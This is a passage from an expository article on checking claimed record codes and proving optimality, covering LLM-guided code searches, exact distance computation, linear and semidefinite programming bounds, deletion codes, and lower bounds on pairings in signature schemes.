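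They checked the distances in SageMath and Magma and published the generator matrices, weight distributions and verification scripts. Grassl then checked the constructions independently and accepted them for CodeTables, though the live tables did not yet include them when the paper appeared. The SageMath check is less independent than the Magma check or Grassl's, because the search had already used SageMath to choose its starting codes.

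Directly prompting GPT-6 Astra also beat the old records at lengths 172 and 200. At length 172 it produced a code with distance 65, above the listed 64 but one short of LinCodeEvolve's. At length 200 both methods beat the old record by one. Their two codes at that length have different numbers of minimum-weight codewords. Reordering a code's positions preserves that number, so neither code is a reordering of the other. Seddas and colleagues claim that their system searches systematically and needs no new prompt for each target.

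### Predicting the distance before computing it

For codes over larger alphabets, the exact check takes more computation, and a search can't run it on every candidate. He, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning discovers new champion codes*, trained a small transformer, adapted from GPT-2, to predict the minimum distance from the generator matrix. The codes use alphabets of seven or eight symbols, and a set of points on a small grid determines each code. A genetic algorithm starts with 300 such sets, then recombines and mutates those with the largest predicted distances for 200 generations.

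On codes kept out of training, the transformer's prediction was off by about 1.05 on average for seven symbols and 1.21 for eight. The transformer can still rank candidates usefully with errors of that size, but its prediction can't be used as evidence of a record, because a new code may beat the old value by less than the average error. Three of the seven LinCodeEvolve codes beat it by exactly one.

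The researchers passed promising candidates to the Brouwer–Zimmermann algorithm, which computes a code's minimum distance exactly. For codes over an eight-symbol alphabet, Magma first tested whether the distance reached the listed record, and only codes that passed got the full computation. The search produced more than 500 "champion" codes, which tie or beat the record, and at least six of them were new. It needed as few as half the exact computations of a random search. These still took so much computation that the researchers left out codes with 30 message symbols, which have 8^30 = 2^90 codewords each.

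Because an exact check follows the transformer's prediction, a bad prediction can't create a false record. Rating a code too high wastes some time on the exact check, while rating it too low may make the search miss a good design. In 501 runs, for example, the search by He and colleagues never found a seven-symbol [36, 19, 12] code, although earlier work had established that one exists.

### Exact distances and estimates for quantum codes

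A quantum code written n, k, d stores k qubits of data in n physical qubits. It detects errors through checks, which are measurements that each involve several qubits. The distance d is the number of qubits affected by the smallest error that passes every check and still alters the data. Other errors pass every check without altering the data, so anyone verifying d has to tell the two kinds apart. Listing every error that passes is infeasible even for codes of moderate size. The best-scoring certified code in *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution* (Liu and Marquardt, 2026) is a 585, 121, 24 code, and more than 2^350 patterns of bit flips pass all of its checks.

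Liu and Marquardt had a language model evolve programs that construct codes with fewer than 600 physical qubits and at most 12 qubits in each check. During the search, they used a graphics processor to look for a small harmful error in each candidate for two seconds, and in the best five from each program for another thirty. The size of any harmful error found is an upper bound on the distance, so these estimates can be too high but not too low. They later certified most of the leading distances exactly by enumerating small errors up to the claimed distance.

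That enumeration was infeasible for two codes, which the paper lists as 510, 40, ≤42 and 578, 32, ≤46. Each upper bound is the lower of two estimates, one from a two-hour run of the researchers' search and one from another program that made a billion random trials for each type of error.

Dropping the ≤ sign from the 510, 40, ≤42 code would change which code looks best. Liu and Marquardt score codes by kd²/n, which is higher for codes that store more data and correct more errors with fewer qubits. The certified 585, 121, 24 code scores 119. The other code would score higher, at 138, if its distance were 42, but lower, at 113, if its distance were 38.

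An estimate of a code's distance can be wrong by far more than four. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search at IBM and compared a widely used estimator with exact optimization. The estimates were up to 12 times too high. For one code that stores 32 qubits in 144, the estimator gave an upper bound of 14 on the distance after 1.5 million trials, but the true distance is 2.

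Exact optimization found the code's distance of 2 in under a second, and the reason for it is simple enough to check by hand. The 144 qubits form 72 pairs, and both members of a pair take part in the same checks for phase errors. Flipping the phase of both changes each check twice or not at all, so no check detects the errors. Some of these double errors alter the stored data. The search had initially converged on codes of this kind, which can store a lot of data but can't correct even a single error.

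An exact distance doesn't show that a code is new, either. The code that appeared to store the most data at distance 12 in this search, 288, 24, 12, is two separate copies of a known 144, 12, 12 code. Cruz-Benito and colleagues caught this by testing whether the network linking qubits to checks was connected.

### Proving or breaking an encryption scheme

The security of a cryptographic scheme can't be checked by computing a quantity like a code's minimum distance. A working attack refutes a security claim, much as a low-weight codeword refutes a claimed minimum distance, but failing to find an attack doesn't prove the claim. That requires a proof that every attacker allowed by the security model will fail. *Fully Automated Analysis of Padding-Based Encryption in the Computational Model* (Barthe, Crespo and colleagues, 2012) describes tools that automatically search for both proofs and attacks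 for a large family of public-key encryption schemes.

These schemes rely on a trapdoor permutation f, a function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a private key can reverse. RSA is the standard example. Applying f directly to a message m is insecure, because an attacker who suspects a particular message can apply f to it and compare the result with the ciphertext. Designers therefore combine m with a random string r and with public hash functions before applying f. In the ZAEP scheme, the ciphertext is f(r ‖ m ⊕ G(r)), where G is a hash function, ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit and ‖ joins them end to end. The receiver reverses f, reads off r, computes G(r) and adds it to the second part to recover m.

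Such a scheme is a short expression made from a few ingredients, so a program can generate candidates by combining them in every way up to a chosen size. Barthe's lecture slides, *Computer-aided cryptography* (2017), put the number of candidates of reasonable size at between one million and a hundred million. Many are useless. If the ciphertext is f(m ⊕ r), for example, the receiver recovers m ⊕ r but can't separate m from r. People can't check the rest by hand. According to the slides, formalizing the security proof of one well-known scheme, OAEP, took six months.

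The tools check each scheme against two kinds of attack. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one and tries to tell which it is. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can also ask for the decryption of any other ciphertext. In both cases, the tools treat the hash functions as random functions that anyone can query, an idealisation known as the random oracle model.

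A small change to a scheme can determine whether an attack works. Suppose the ciphertext has two parts, f(r) and m ⊕ r. An attacker XORs a suspected message with the second part, applies f to the result and compares it with the first part. They match exactly when the guess is right, so the scheme is broken. If the second part is m ⊕ G(r) instead, this attack fails, because computing G(r) requires r. The new scheme is still open to a chosen-ciphertext attack. The attacker flips one bit of the second part and asks for the decryption, which is m with that bit flipped.

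A proof goes through a series of small changes to the attack game, each of which barely alters the attacker's chance of winning. For ZAEP under a chosen-plaintext attack, the argument runs as follows:

1. Replace G(r) with a fresh random string s. Attackers can notice this only if they have queried G at exactly r.
2. The string m ⊕ s is as random as s itself, whatever m is. The ciphertext can therefore be replaced with f(r ‖ s), which contains no information about m, and the attacker can only guess.
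3. The remaining danger is that the attacker queries G at r. To do that with more than a negligible chance, the attacker would have to recover r from f(r ‖ s). If this is infeasible, the scheme is secure.

Each step follows a general rule, so a program can search for a sequence of rules that ends in a game the attacker can't win. The result depends on the assumption in step 3. If f left r readable and scrambled only the other part, reversing f completely would still be hard, but an attacker could read r, compute G(r) and test a suspected message. The proof therefore needs a stronger assumption than that f is hard to reverse as a whole.

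In the 2012 version of the work, Barthe and colleagues explored more than 1.3 million schemes and proved over 250,000 of them secure against chosen-plaintext attacks and 17,000 against chosen-ciphertext attacks. According to the lecture slides, the toolset, later named ZooCrypt, was run on one million candidates. It determined whether they were secure against chosen-plaintext attacks in 99.5 percent of cases and against chosen-ciphertext attacks in 80 percent. About 5,000 schemes remained undecided for the first kind of attack and 200,000 for the second, and Barthe lists manual inspection as the way to handle them.

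Undecided schemes limit what anyone can conclude about the best scheme in the collection, because any of them may be secure. To show that a scheme is the shortest one that withstands chosen-ciphertext attacks, a researcher would need an attack on every shorter candidate, so a single undecided one would leave the claim open.

### Rules for an independent check

A checking program can have bugs too. An independent check should start from the written claim and the published design, and use a new program that is written from the definition and shares no code with the scorer that guided the search. Reusing the faulty scorer described earlier, which compared each word only with the next one, would give the same wrong distance and seem to confirm it. Using a different method also helps, since an error in a Brouwer–Zimmermann program is unlikely to reappear in a plain enumeration.

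Before running the program on a new design, the checker should confirm that it reproduces known answers. The 7-bit Hamming code with 4 message bits has seven codewords of weight 3, seven of weight 4 and one of weight 7. Matching all three counts is a stricter test than matching the distance of 3. The sum of the weights provides another test for any binary linear code in which no position is 0 in every codeword. Each position is then 1 in exactly half the codewords, so the weights must add up to n·2^(k−1), where n is the code's length and k is the number of message bits. The total is 56 for the Hamming code and 192,937,984 for a [184, 21] code.

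The program should also reject designs that the checker has deliberately spoiled. If the checker replaces one row of a 21-row matrix with the sum of two others, the program should report that the rows are not independent. If the checker puts in a row of weight 60, the program should report a distance of at most 60.

A program that computes a code's minimum distance should detect a single wrong bit in the generator matrix. The [184, 21, 72] code that Seddas and colleagues published has 9,826 codewords of weight 72. If these are spread evenly, flipping one bit of the matrix lowers the weight of about 1,900 of them to 71, so a program that still reports 72 has a bug. An encryption tool can be tested on the broken scheme with f(r) and m ⊕ r, where it should find the attack and no proof.

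The program's output should distinguish an exact value from a bound, and both from a run that hit its time limit. Cruz-Benito and colleagues call a distance exact only when the optimization has proved that no smaller harmful error exists. If it stops earlier, they keep the ≤ sign, as in their 360, 12, ≤24 code. Such a result does not confirm that the distance is at least 24, however long the program ran.

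## Proving that no code can do better

Computing a code's exact minimum distance shows only that this distance is achievable. Proving that no code can do better requires an upper bound, which several general methods can produce without listing any codes. These methods differ in strength, and for most parameters even the strongest gives a bound above what the best known code achieves, so a better code might exist.

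### Sphere packing

Take a code with minimum distance 7 and collect, for each codeword, all the words that differ from it in at most three places. No word can belong to two of these collections, because two codewords within three places of the same word would be within six places of each other. Coding theorists call the collections balls of radius 3. The same reasoning applies to balls of radius t whenever the minimum distance is at least 2t + 1. Since the balls don't overlap and there are only 2^n words of length n, a code with M codewords must satisfy

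M · (1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, t)) ≤ 2^n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. The bracket counts the words in one ball.

The Golay code has length 23, 12 message bits and distance 7. A ball of radius 3 holds 1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771 = 2,048 words, or 2^11, so the code's 2^12 disjoint balls hold 2^23 words, which is every word of length 23. No code of that length with distance 7, linear or not, can have more codewords. A code with 4,096 words of length 23 also cannot have distance 8, because deleting one position would leave 4,096 words of length 22 at distance 7 or more, and their balls would hold 7.3 million words when only 4.2 million exist.

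The perfect fit also has a consequence that a program can check. Any word with four ones lies in exactly one ball, and the codeword at its centre must have seven ones, four of them in the same places. Every set of four positions therefore belongs to exactly one codeword of weight 7. There are 8,855 such sets, and each codeword of weight 7 contains 35 of them, so the code has 253 codewords of that weight. The *Handbook of Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) lists this pattern as the Steiner system S(4, 7, 23).

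Few codes fill the space so completely. Deleting one position from a code of length 6 and distance 4 leaves words of length 5 that are at least distance 3 apart. Each ball of radius 1 around a codeword then contains six of the 32 possible words, so sphere packing allows up to five codewords. This bound is too weak to prove that the four-word code introduced at the start is the largest possible.

### The Griesmer bound

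For linear codes with few message bits, the Griesmer bound is often much stronger. A linear code of length n with k message bits and distance d must satisfy

n ≥ d + ⌈d/2⌉ + ⌈d/4⌉ + … + ⌈d/2^(k−1)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

To see why, take a codeword c with exactly d ones, and let v be any codeword other than c and the zero word. Suppose v has a ones in the positions where c has ones, and w ones elsewhere. Then v has weight a + w, and v + c has weight (d − a) + w. Both are nonzero codewords, so both weights are at least d. Adding the two inequalities gives d + 2w ≥ 2d, so w is at least d/2. Deleting the d positions where c has ones therefore leaves a linear code with k − 1 message bits and a distance of at least ⌈d/2⌉. Repeating the deletion removes at least ⌈d/2⌉ more positions, then ⌈d/4⌉, and so on until no message bits remain.

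A [15, 5, 7] code meets the bound, since 7 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 15. Raising the distance to 8 or adding a sixth message bit would require length 16, so no linear code of length 15 can improve one without reducing the other. The bound also rules out a linear code with eight words of length 6 at distance 4, because 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. It applies only to linear codes, so it doesn't rule out a nonlinear code with five words of that length and distance. Nonlinear codes can be larger than linear ones, as with the Nordstrom–Robinson code, which has 256 words of length 16 at distance 6, twice as many as any linear code with that length and distance.

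For the [184, 21, 72] code that LinCodeEvolve found, the Griesmer sum is 159. The code is 25 positions longer than the bound demands, so the bound leaves open whether distance 73 is possible. Here is the largest distance that each bound permits for four kinds of linear code:

| Length and message bits | Best known distance | Sphere packing permits | Griesmer permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
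| 23 and 12 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 50 and 25 | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| 184 and 21 | 72 | 118 | 84 |

Neither bound is always better, but a checker can compute both in seconds and use the smaller value. If neither matches the code's distance, whether the code is optimal remains an open question until someone finds a stronger argument.

### Delsarte's linear-programming bound

Philippe Delsarte's method, from the early 1970s, uses the distances between codewords. Let A_i be the average number of codewords at distance i from a given codeword, taken over the whole code. A_0 = 1, because it counts each codeword itself. For length 6 and minimum distance 4, the only other terms that can be nonzero are A_4, A_5 and A_6, so the number of codewords is M = 1 + A_4 + A_5 + A_6.

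These averages can't take arbitrary values, and one inequality between them is enough to settle this case:

A_4 + 2A_5 + 3A_6 ≤ 3.

The proof replaces every 0 in the code by +1 and every 1 by −1. It then multiplies two codewords x and y position by position and adds up the six products. Each position where they agree contributes +1 and each position where they differ contributes −1, so the total is 6 − 2d(x, y), where d(x, y) is their distance. The proof sums this total over all ordered pairs of codewords, including each codeword paired with itself. In any one position, if p codewords have +1 and q have −1, the products over all pairs add up to (p − q)². The grand total is therefore a sum of six squares, one for each position, and can't be negative.

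Counted by distance instead, each codeword contributes 6 when paired with itself, −2 for every codeword at distance 4, −4 for every one at distance 5 and −6 for every one at distance 6. Dividing the grand total by M gives

6 − 2A_4 − 4A_5 − 6A_6 ≥ 0,

and halving this gives the inequality above. Since A_4 + A_5 + A_6 is at most A_4 + 2A_5 + 3A_6, a code has at most 1 + 3 = 4 words. The code 000000, 111100, 110011, 001111 has four, so it is optimal among all codes of length 6 and distance 4, linear or not. In its case the inequality is an equality. Every position holds two zeros and two ones, so all six squares are zero.

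The argument's only choice was to multiply the inequality by 1/2, so that number is the whole certificate. A checker adds half the inequality to M = 1 + A_4 + A_5 + A_6. The coefficient of A_4 becomes 1 − 1 = 0, that of A_5 becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and that of A_6 becomes 1 − 3 = −2. None is positive, so M can't exceed the constant term, 1 + 3 = 4. These sums replace a search through 7,624,512 sets of five words. A multiplier of 1/3 would prove nothing because it would leave A_4 with a positive coefficient, and a multiplier of 1 would give a correct but weaker bound of 7.

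The same multiplier idea gives a formula whenever the distance is more than half the length. Multiplying by 1/(2d − n) shows that M is at most 2d/(2d − n), which coding theorists know as the Plotkin bound. For smaller distances, more inequalities are necessary, and Delsarte's method supplies one for each k from 1 to n. Instead of looking at one position, look at k positions together and multiply the signs in all of them. The sum over all pairs of codewords is again a square. Adding these squares over every choice of k positions gives

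Σ A_i · K_k(i) ≥ 0, with K_k(i) = Σ (−1)^j · C(i, j) · C(n − i, k − j),

where the first sum runs over i from 0 to n and the second over j from 0 to k. Here j counts how many of the k chosen positions are among the i places where two codewords differ. For k = 1, the formula gives n − 2i, the quantity in the worked example.

Finding the largest M that satisfies all these inequalities is a linear program, which software routinely solves even with thousands of variables. The software also returns multipliers y_1, …, y_n that prove the answer. If none of them is negative and 1 + Σ y_k K_k(i) is zero or less for every distance i from d to n, then M is at most 1 + Σ y_k C(n, k). A code of length 184 needs at most 184 multipliers, which a short program can check in exact arithmetic. The same kind of certificate works for linear programs from other parts of coding theory. In the project that Yeung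 describes, it reproduced 24 out of 24 published linear-programming values as exact fractions.

### Semidefinite bounds

Delsarte's inequalities compare codewords only two at a time, but they can be restated in a form that extends to larger groups. The restatement uses a table with a row and a column for each of the 2^n words. An entry is 1/M if its row's word and its column's word both belong to the code, and 0 otherwise. If each word is assigned a real number and each entry is multiplied by the numbers of its row and column, the results add up to the square of the sum of the codewords' numbers, divided by M. This total is never negative, whatever the numbers are. Mathematicians call a symmetric table with this property positive semidefinite.

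The entries of this table add up to M. The table is positive semidefinite, its diagonal adds up to 1, it has no negative entries, and its entry is 0 for any two different words closer than d. The largest sum of entries among all tables with these four properties is therefore an upper bound on the size of every code. This maximum is the Delsarte bound in another form. The table is enormous, but by symmetry one can assume that each entry depends only on the distance between its two words. This leaves at most n + 1 unknowns and reduces the problem to the small linear program.

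Gijswijt, Mittelmann and Schrijver (2010), in *Semidefinite code bounds based on quadruple distances*, applied the same idea to sets of up to four codewords. Symmetry still reduces the problem a great deal, but to a semidefinite program instead of a linear one, so the unknowns must form positive semidefinite matrices. The extra information closed one long-standing gap by lowering the upper bound for length 20 and distance 8 from 274 to 256. A code with 256 words was already known, so it is optimal.

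That code comes from the Golay code. Adding a parity bit to every Golay codeword gives the extended Golay code, which has 4,096 words of length 24 at distance 8. Keeping only the words with 0 in one chosen position, then deleting that position, halves the number of words and shortens them by one bit. Doing this four times leaves 4,096/16 = 256 words of length 20. The bound at length 20 also limits longer codes. If a code of length 21 had more than 512 words, more than 256 of them would share the same first bit, and deleting it would give too large a code of length 20. The same argument applies at each further length, so the maximum is 512 at length 21, 1,024 at length 22, 2,048 at length 23 and 4,096 at length 24. One semidefinite computation therefore also implies that the extended Golay code is optimal.

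### From solver output to a proof

Semidefinite solvers work in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every number to a limited number of digits. In 2010, this rounding caused the standard double-precision solvers to stop early without a usable solution for several of the cases, and Gijswijt and colleagues had to repeat the work at higher precision. The longest run they list took 43 days.

Even a solver that finishes returns an approximation, and small errors can change a bound. For length 18 and distance 6, the computed value was 673.005. A code has a whole number of words, so the bound is 673. An error that lowered the value by 0.01 would have given a bound of 672, which the method doesn't prove. Anglès Munné and Huber (2026), in *SDP bounds on quantum codes*, warn that numerical errors can at worst lead to "entirely spurious bounds".

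Suppose that in the length-6 example a solver returns the multiplier 0.4999999 instead of 1/2. The coefficient of A_4 is then 0.0000002 instead of 0, and because it is positive, the multiplier does not prove a bound. Rounding the multiplier up to 0.51 makes every coefficient negative and gives a bound of 1 + 6 × 0.51 = 4.06. Since M is a whole number, this still proves that M is at most 4. Any multiplier that is at least 1/2 and less than 2/3 would work. Dostert, de Laat and Moustrou (2020) state the general rule in *Exact semidefinite programming bounds for packing problems* that any rigorous upper bound below N + 1 is enough to prove that a configuration of N objects is optimal.

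The certificate for a semidefinite program includes matrices that must be positive semidefinite, as well as multipliers that must be nonnegative. The usual method replaces the decimal entries with nearby fractions, adjusts these until every equation holds exactly, and then checks positive semidefiniteness with exact arithmetic. A matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive will pass this check if the changes are small enough, but one with a zero eigenvalue may fail. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with every entry equal to 1 is positive semidefinite. If rounding changes the two off-diagonal entries to 1.001, its quadratic form at (1, −1) is 1 + 1 − 2.002 = −0.002, so the matrix is no longer positive semidefinite.

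A researcher who needs only a bound below N + 1 can accept a value slightly weaker than the limit, like the 4.06 above, but some proofs need the exact value. Earlier researchers had placed 183 points on a hemisphere in eight dimensions so that any two were at least 60 degrees apart, and a numerical bound very close to 183 showed that no more would fit. To prove that no other arrangement of 183 points works, apart from rotations of this one, Dostert and colleagues needed a solution whose value was exactly 183. They looked for the exact equations behind the solver's near-zero numbers and set those numbers to zero. *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds* (2024) describes turning floating-point output into an exact optimal solution as its main technical obstacle.

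Exact certificates are now practical for large collections of bounds. Anglès Munné and Huber published rational certificates that improve 18 upper bounds on the size of quantum codes with 6 to 19 qubits. Marosi (2026), in *New upper and lower bounds on covering codes K_q(n,R)*, applied the same approach to covering codes. A covering code must have a codeword within R places of every word. The aim is to use as few codewords as possible, so proving that no code can do better means proving a lower bound. Football pools players face this problem when they look for the fewest slips that guarantee one with at most one wrong result.

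Counting balls gives the simplest converse here too, since the balls must together contain every word. For words of length 10 over six symbols with R = 4, this shows that at least 411 codewords are necessary. Finer counting had raised the bound to 417, and Marosi's certificate raises it to 441. This is one of 58 lower bounds that Marosi's paper improves. The smallest known code, also from the paper, has 2,751 words. For each improved bound, a separate checking program receives only the three parameters and the certificate, builds the semidefinite program itself and verifies the certificate in exact arithmetic. A checker that loaded the semidefinite program from the solver's files would repeat any mistake in them.

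Such a mistake matters because a certificate proves a bound for the program as written, which may not describe codes correctly. One test is to check real codes against the program's constraints. Every code of the right kind must satisfy all of them, so if one fails, the program is wrong. For example, if someone mistyped the length-6 inequality as A_4 + 2A_5 + 3A_6 ≤ 2, the certificate would give a false maximum of three words. The four-word code has A_4 = 3, so it would violate this inequality and reveal the error.

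*A new upper bound for A(19,6,8)* (2026) reports tests of this kind for words of length 19 with exactly eight ones and distance 6. Its author wrote the software with help from GPT and Claude. Two codes from a random search, with 227 and 221 words, satisfied all 9,126 constraints in exact arithmetic. The same program generator also reproduced another researcher's published bounds of 312 and 463. These tests would catch a constraint that wrongly excludes either code, but not every error. The certificate and verification program are available only on request, so a reader can't confirm the bound from the paper alone.

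### Gaps in the tables

For most parameters, the best upper bound is larger than the best known code, so that code hasn't been proved optimal. Gijswijt and colleagues listed 29 combinations of length and distance in 2010, and the upper bound matched the size of the best known code in only one, a code with 256 words of length 20. At length 17 and distance 6, for example, the best known code had 256 words and the best upper bound was 340.

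A gap can also persist at modest lengths for linear codes. Seddas and colleagues used LinCodeEvolve to find a [50, 25, 10] code with a very short description. Its generator matrix is a 25 × 25 identity matrix next to a second square block, in which each row is the previous one rotated by one place. The distance of 10 matches the best known, and the upper bound is 12, so the true maximum is 10, 11 or 12. Proving this code optimal would require ruling out 11 and 12. Disproving it would take only one better matrix, but there are 2^625 ways to fill the second block.

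A large gap between a known code and the upper bound may mean that the bound is loose, not that the code is poor, so Seddas and colleagues used gaps only as a first filter when choosing targets.

The best known values can change quickly. *New lower bounds for binary constant-weight codes* (2026) reports a code of 2,979 words, each of length 23 with ten ones. The researchers submitted it to the maintainer of the standard table on 20 July 2026, and a note added the next day reports that the table already listed 2,981. A table entry can also be worse than a value derived from another entry in the same table. Marosi noticed that one entry for covering codes over 17 symbols gave 252,735 words as the smallest known, although a standard construction applied to another entry gives 17 × 14,424 = 245,208. A checker should therefore try the standard constructions on neighbouring entries before accepting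 that a design sets a record.

### Codes for deleted bits

Balls give a simple bound for flipped bits because they all have the same size. With deletions, the sizes differ. Removing one bit from 000000 always leaves 00000, while removing one from 010101 can leave six different words. A code corrects one deletion if no shorter word can come from two different codewords, so an upper bound has to account for how many shorter words each codeword can produce.

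A code of length 4 that corrects one deletion has at most four codewords. Removing a suitable bit turns any word of length 4 into 000, 100, 011 or 111. For example, 0101 can become 011, and 1010 can become 100. No two codewords can become the same one of these four words, because a decoder that received it could not tell which codeword was sent.

The Varshamov–Tenengolts code reaches this limit. It consists of every n-bit word in which the positions of the ones add up to a multiple of n + 1. At length 4, these words are 0000, 1001, 0110 and 1111, with totals of 0, 5, 5 and 10. Removing one bit from each gives the sets {000}, {001, 101, 100}, {110, 010, 011} and {111}, no two of which share a word.

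For longer words, a linear program extends this argument by giving each shorter word a weight, possibly a fraction, so that the shorter words obtainable from any one word have a total weight of at least 1. The sum of all the weights is an upper bound on the number of codewords, and the list of weights is a certificate of that bound. In the length-4 example, four of the shorter words have weight 1 and the other four have weight 0.

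These bounds leave gaps at finite lengths even though the Varshamov–Tenengolts codes are asymptotically optimal. The June 2026 version of Weindel and Heckel's paper lists a code of 316 words at length 12, where the upper bound is 320. At length 20 the code has 49,940 words and the bound is 53,202, so a larger code remains possible, though researchers conjecture that none exists.

Weindel and Heckel's search had a language model write functions that rank all words of a given length. A simple program then went through the ranking and added every word that didn't conflict with those already chosen. After the researchers added a sentence to the prompt about looking at patterns and the number of ones and zeros, the search found a function that produces the Varshamov–Tenengolts code. They proved that it does so at every length, so any proof about that code also applies to the function's output.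 Although the code probably appeared in the model's training data, they regard the result as a genuine rediscovery because the search never produced the code's standard formula.

Another function from the same project shows why such a proof matters. It matched the Varshamov–Tenengolts sizes at every length from 6 to 14, but at length 15 it produced 2,042 words instead of 2,048, and at length 16 only 2,474 instead of 3,856. Tests up to length 14 would not have revealed these shortfalls.

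For two deletions, the search improved on earlier explicit constructions, but in the paper's comparison a general-purpose graph solver finds larger codes from length 13 on. At length 16, an explicit construction gives 30 codewords and an earlier search gave 176. The language model's best listed function gives 200, and the graph solver reaches 215. The upper bound is 487, so the solver's code may have fewer than half the codewords of the largest possible code.

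The paper's results for single edits over a four-letter alphabet show that relying on a single source can understate the best known code size. For words of length 6, Weindel and Heckel mark 113 words as the best known size. The graph solver found that code, while the language model's function reached 101. But the public table that Yeung's project later improved on already listed 114, from a search in 2011–2012. At length 7, the paper's best value of 352 is also below the table's 356, but at length 9 its 3,717 is above the table's 3,451.

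Their upper bound for length 6 is 212, but a tighter one was available. Litjens, Polak and Schrijver (2016) proved in *Semidefinite bounds for nonbinary codes based on quadruples* that a set of length-6 words over four letters has at most 176 members if every two differ in at least three places. Any code that corrects a single edit must meet this condition, because if two of its words differed in only two places, one substitution in each could produce the same word. The limit of 176 therefore applies to these codes too.

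## Proving that no cryptographic scheme of a kind can do better

The converses for codes come from counting words or adding up distances. A cryptographic design class contains only secure schemes, so proving its converse means showing that every scheme that uses fewer resources is insecure. One usually assumes that such a scheme exists and constructs an attack on it, relying on little about the scheme except its low resource use.

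Suppose a scheme encrypts a two-bit message under a one-bit key. An attacker who intercepts the ciphertext can decrypt it with both keys and get at most two candidate messages, which rules out at least two of the four possible messages. The same argument applies to any encryption algorithm whose key is shorter than the message, so no such scheme hides the message completely. The one-time pad, which adds one random key bit to each message bit, does hide it completely with a key exactly as long as the message, so its key length is optimal. AES can protect gigabytes of data with a 128-bit key because it only has to resist attackers who can't try every key.

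### Pairings and generic attackers

Barthe and colleagues proved a converse of this kind for the signature schemes mentioned at the start, where the objective is the number of pairings in verification. The schemes use groups in which anyone can compute G^x from a generator G and a number x, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover x from G^x. Multiplying G^x by G^y gives G^(x+y), so anyone can add two hidden numbers without learning them.

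Multiplying hidden numbers requires a pairing, a function e that takes one element from each of two groups. If G and H generate these groups, then e(G^x, H^y) = e(G, H)^(xy). The result lies in a third group, whose elements can't be paired again, so only one multiplication is possible. In the Type II setting, anyone can convert H^x into G^x, but the reverse is infeasible. In the Type III setting, both conversions are infeasible.

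In a structure-preserving signature scheme, the public key, the message and the signature all consist of group elements, and the verifier checks equations between products of pairings. This format makes it easier to prove possession of a valid signature without revealing it, which is useful in protocols such as group signatures. A pairing that involves only the key and public constants is the same for every signature, so the verifier can compute it once and store it.

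The generic group model is an idealisation in which attackers can multiply group elements, compare them, convert them where the setting allows it, and apply the pairing, but can't exploit the way a computer represents an element as bits. Every element they compute is a combination of elements they have received, so security becomes a question of algebra.

This idealisation affects the two halves of an optimality claim differently. A converse based on attacks that use only group operations carries over to practice, because those attacks also work in real groups. Achievability relies on a security proof in the model, which does not rule out attacks that exploit a particular group's representation.

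### Fewer than three pairings

Earlier work had shown that a secure Type II scheme needs at least two elements in the key, two in the signature and one verification equation. Barthe and colleagues proved that a scheme meeting all of these minimums needs at least three pairings if attackers can choose which messages the signer signs, and that the verifier can precompute at most one of them. If attackers see only signatures on random messages, the minimum is two pairings, and the verifier can precompute neither.

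The proof of the three-pairing bound starts with the most general equation that a verifier could check with two pairings. Lower-case letters stand for the hidden numbers, with m for the message, r and s for the signature, and v and w for the key. Each pairing multiplies one sum of these numbers by another. Reversible substitutions, such as replacing r with r + 3s, remove most of the equation's many unknown constants without affecting security. In the main case, where both key elements are in the group of G, only a few short equations remain.

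One of them is equivalent to

m + v = (r + w)·s.

An attacker who holds a signature (r, s) on m can add 1 to r and s to m. Both sides grow by s, so (r + 1, s) is a valid signature on the new message m + s. The attacker needs only two multiplications of group elements and never learns any of the hidden numbers. (If s were always 0, the new message would be the old one, but the signature would then contain a useless element, which the earlier bounds rule out.)

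Another remaining equation needs a different attack:

s + w = (r + v)·m.

The attacker asks for a signature on the message that hides 0. The right side of the verification equation is then zero, so the signature contains s₁ = −w. The attacker then asks for a signature on the message that hides 1, which satisfies s₂ + w = r₂ + v, so −v = s₁ + r₂ − s₂. The attacker now has group elements that hide −v and −w. Using these as r and s makes both sides zero for every m, so they form a valid signature on any message.

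This attack works only if the attacker can choose the messages. Every other two-pairing equation fails even when the attacker sees only signatures on random messages, so only this equation could support a two-pairing scheme secure against that weaker attacker. Barthe and colleagues built such a scheme, in which the signer signs M by picking a random r and returning H^r and M^(r+v)·H^(−w). They proved it secure in the generic group model against attackers who see signatures on random messages. The attackers must not know the discrete logarithms of those messages, because with two of them they could cancel w and recover H^v.

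One pairing isn't enough even against the weaker attacker. If the message and signature appear in only one pairing, the proof treats the two elements in that pairing as a new signature. The verification equation then no longer contains the message, so a signature on one message would be valid for every other message.

### Searching for schemes that reach the bound

Barthe and colleagues also built a tool that generates signature schemes from a template and tests them. In their search, the key has two random elements, V = G^v and W = G^w, and the signature has two elements, R and S. R contains a fresh random number, and in some candidates w is added to it. S contains an expression in the random number, the key and the message, whose coefficients are all 0 or 1.

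For each candidate, the tool has to find a way for anyone to verify a signature. It lists every product that a pairing can form from the public elements and uses linear algebra to look for combinations that always equal zero. Suppose R hides r and S hides s = (v·m + w)/r. A verifier can use the pairing to form the products r·s, v·m and w·1, then verify the signature by checking that r·s − v·m − w = 0. If no combination always equals zero, the candidate is useless as a signature scheme.

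The search generated 2,004 schemes, which fall into 1,024 classes. Schemes in the same class differ only by reversible substitutions, so they are either all secure or all insecure. Of these classes, 651 had no verification equation. The tool found attacks on 333 classes and security proofs for 30, and it left ten undecided, partly because of a 30-second time limit.

Every scheme with a proof needed at least three pairings, which led the researchers to look for a theorem establishing that bound. The search alone could not have established it for all coefficients, as the theorem does, because the search template allows only 0 and 1. The theorem also covers the ten undecided classes, so they don't weaken the bound. The search for padding-based encryption schemes had no such theorem, so its undecided candidates left open what the shortest secure scheme is.

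The best new scheme is the one with r·s = v·m + w. The signer picks a random nonzero r and returns R = H^r and S = (M^v·H^w)^(1/r). The verifier converts R into G^r and checks that

e(G^r, S) = e(V, M)·e(W, H).

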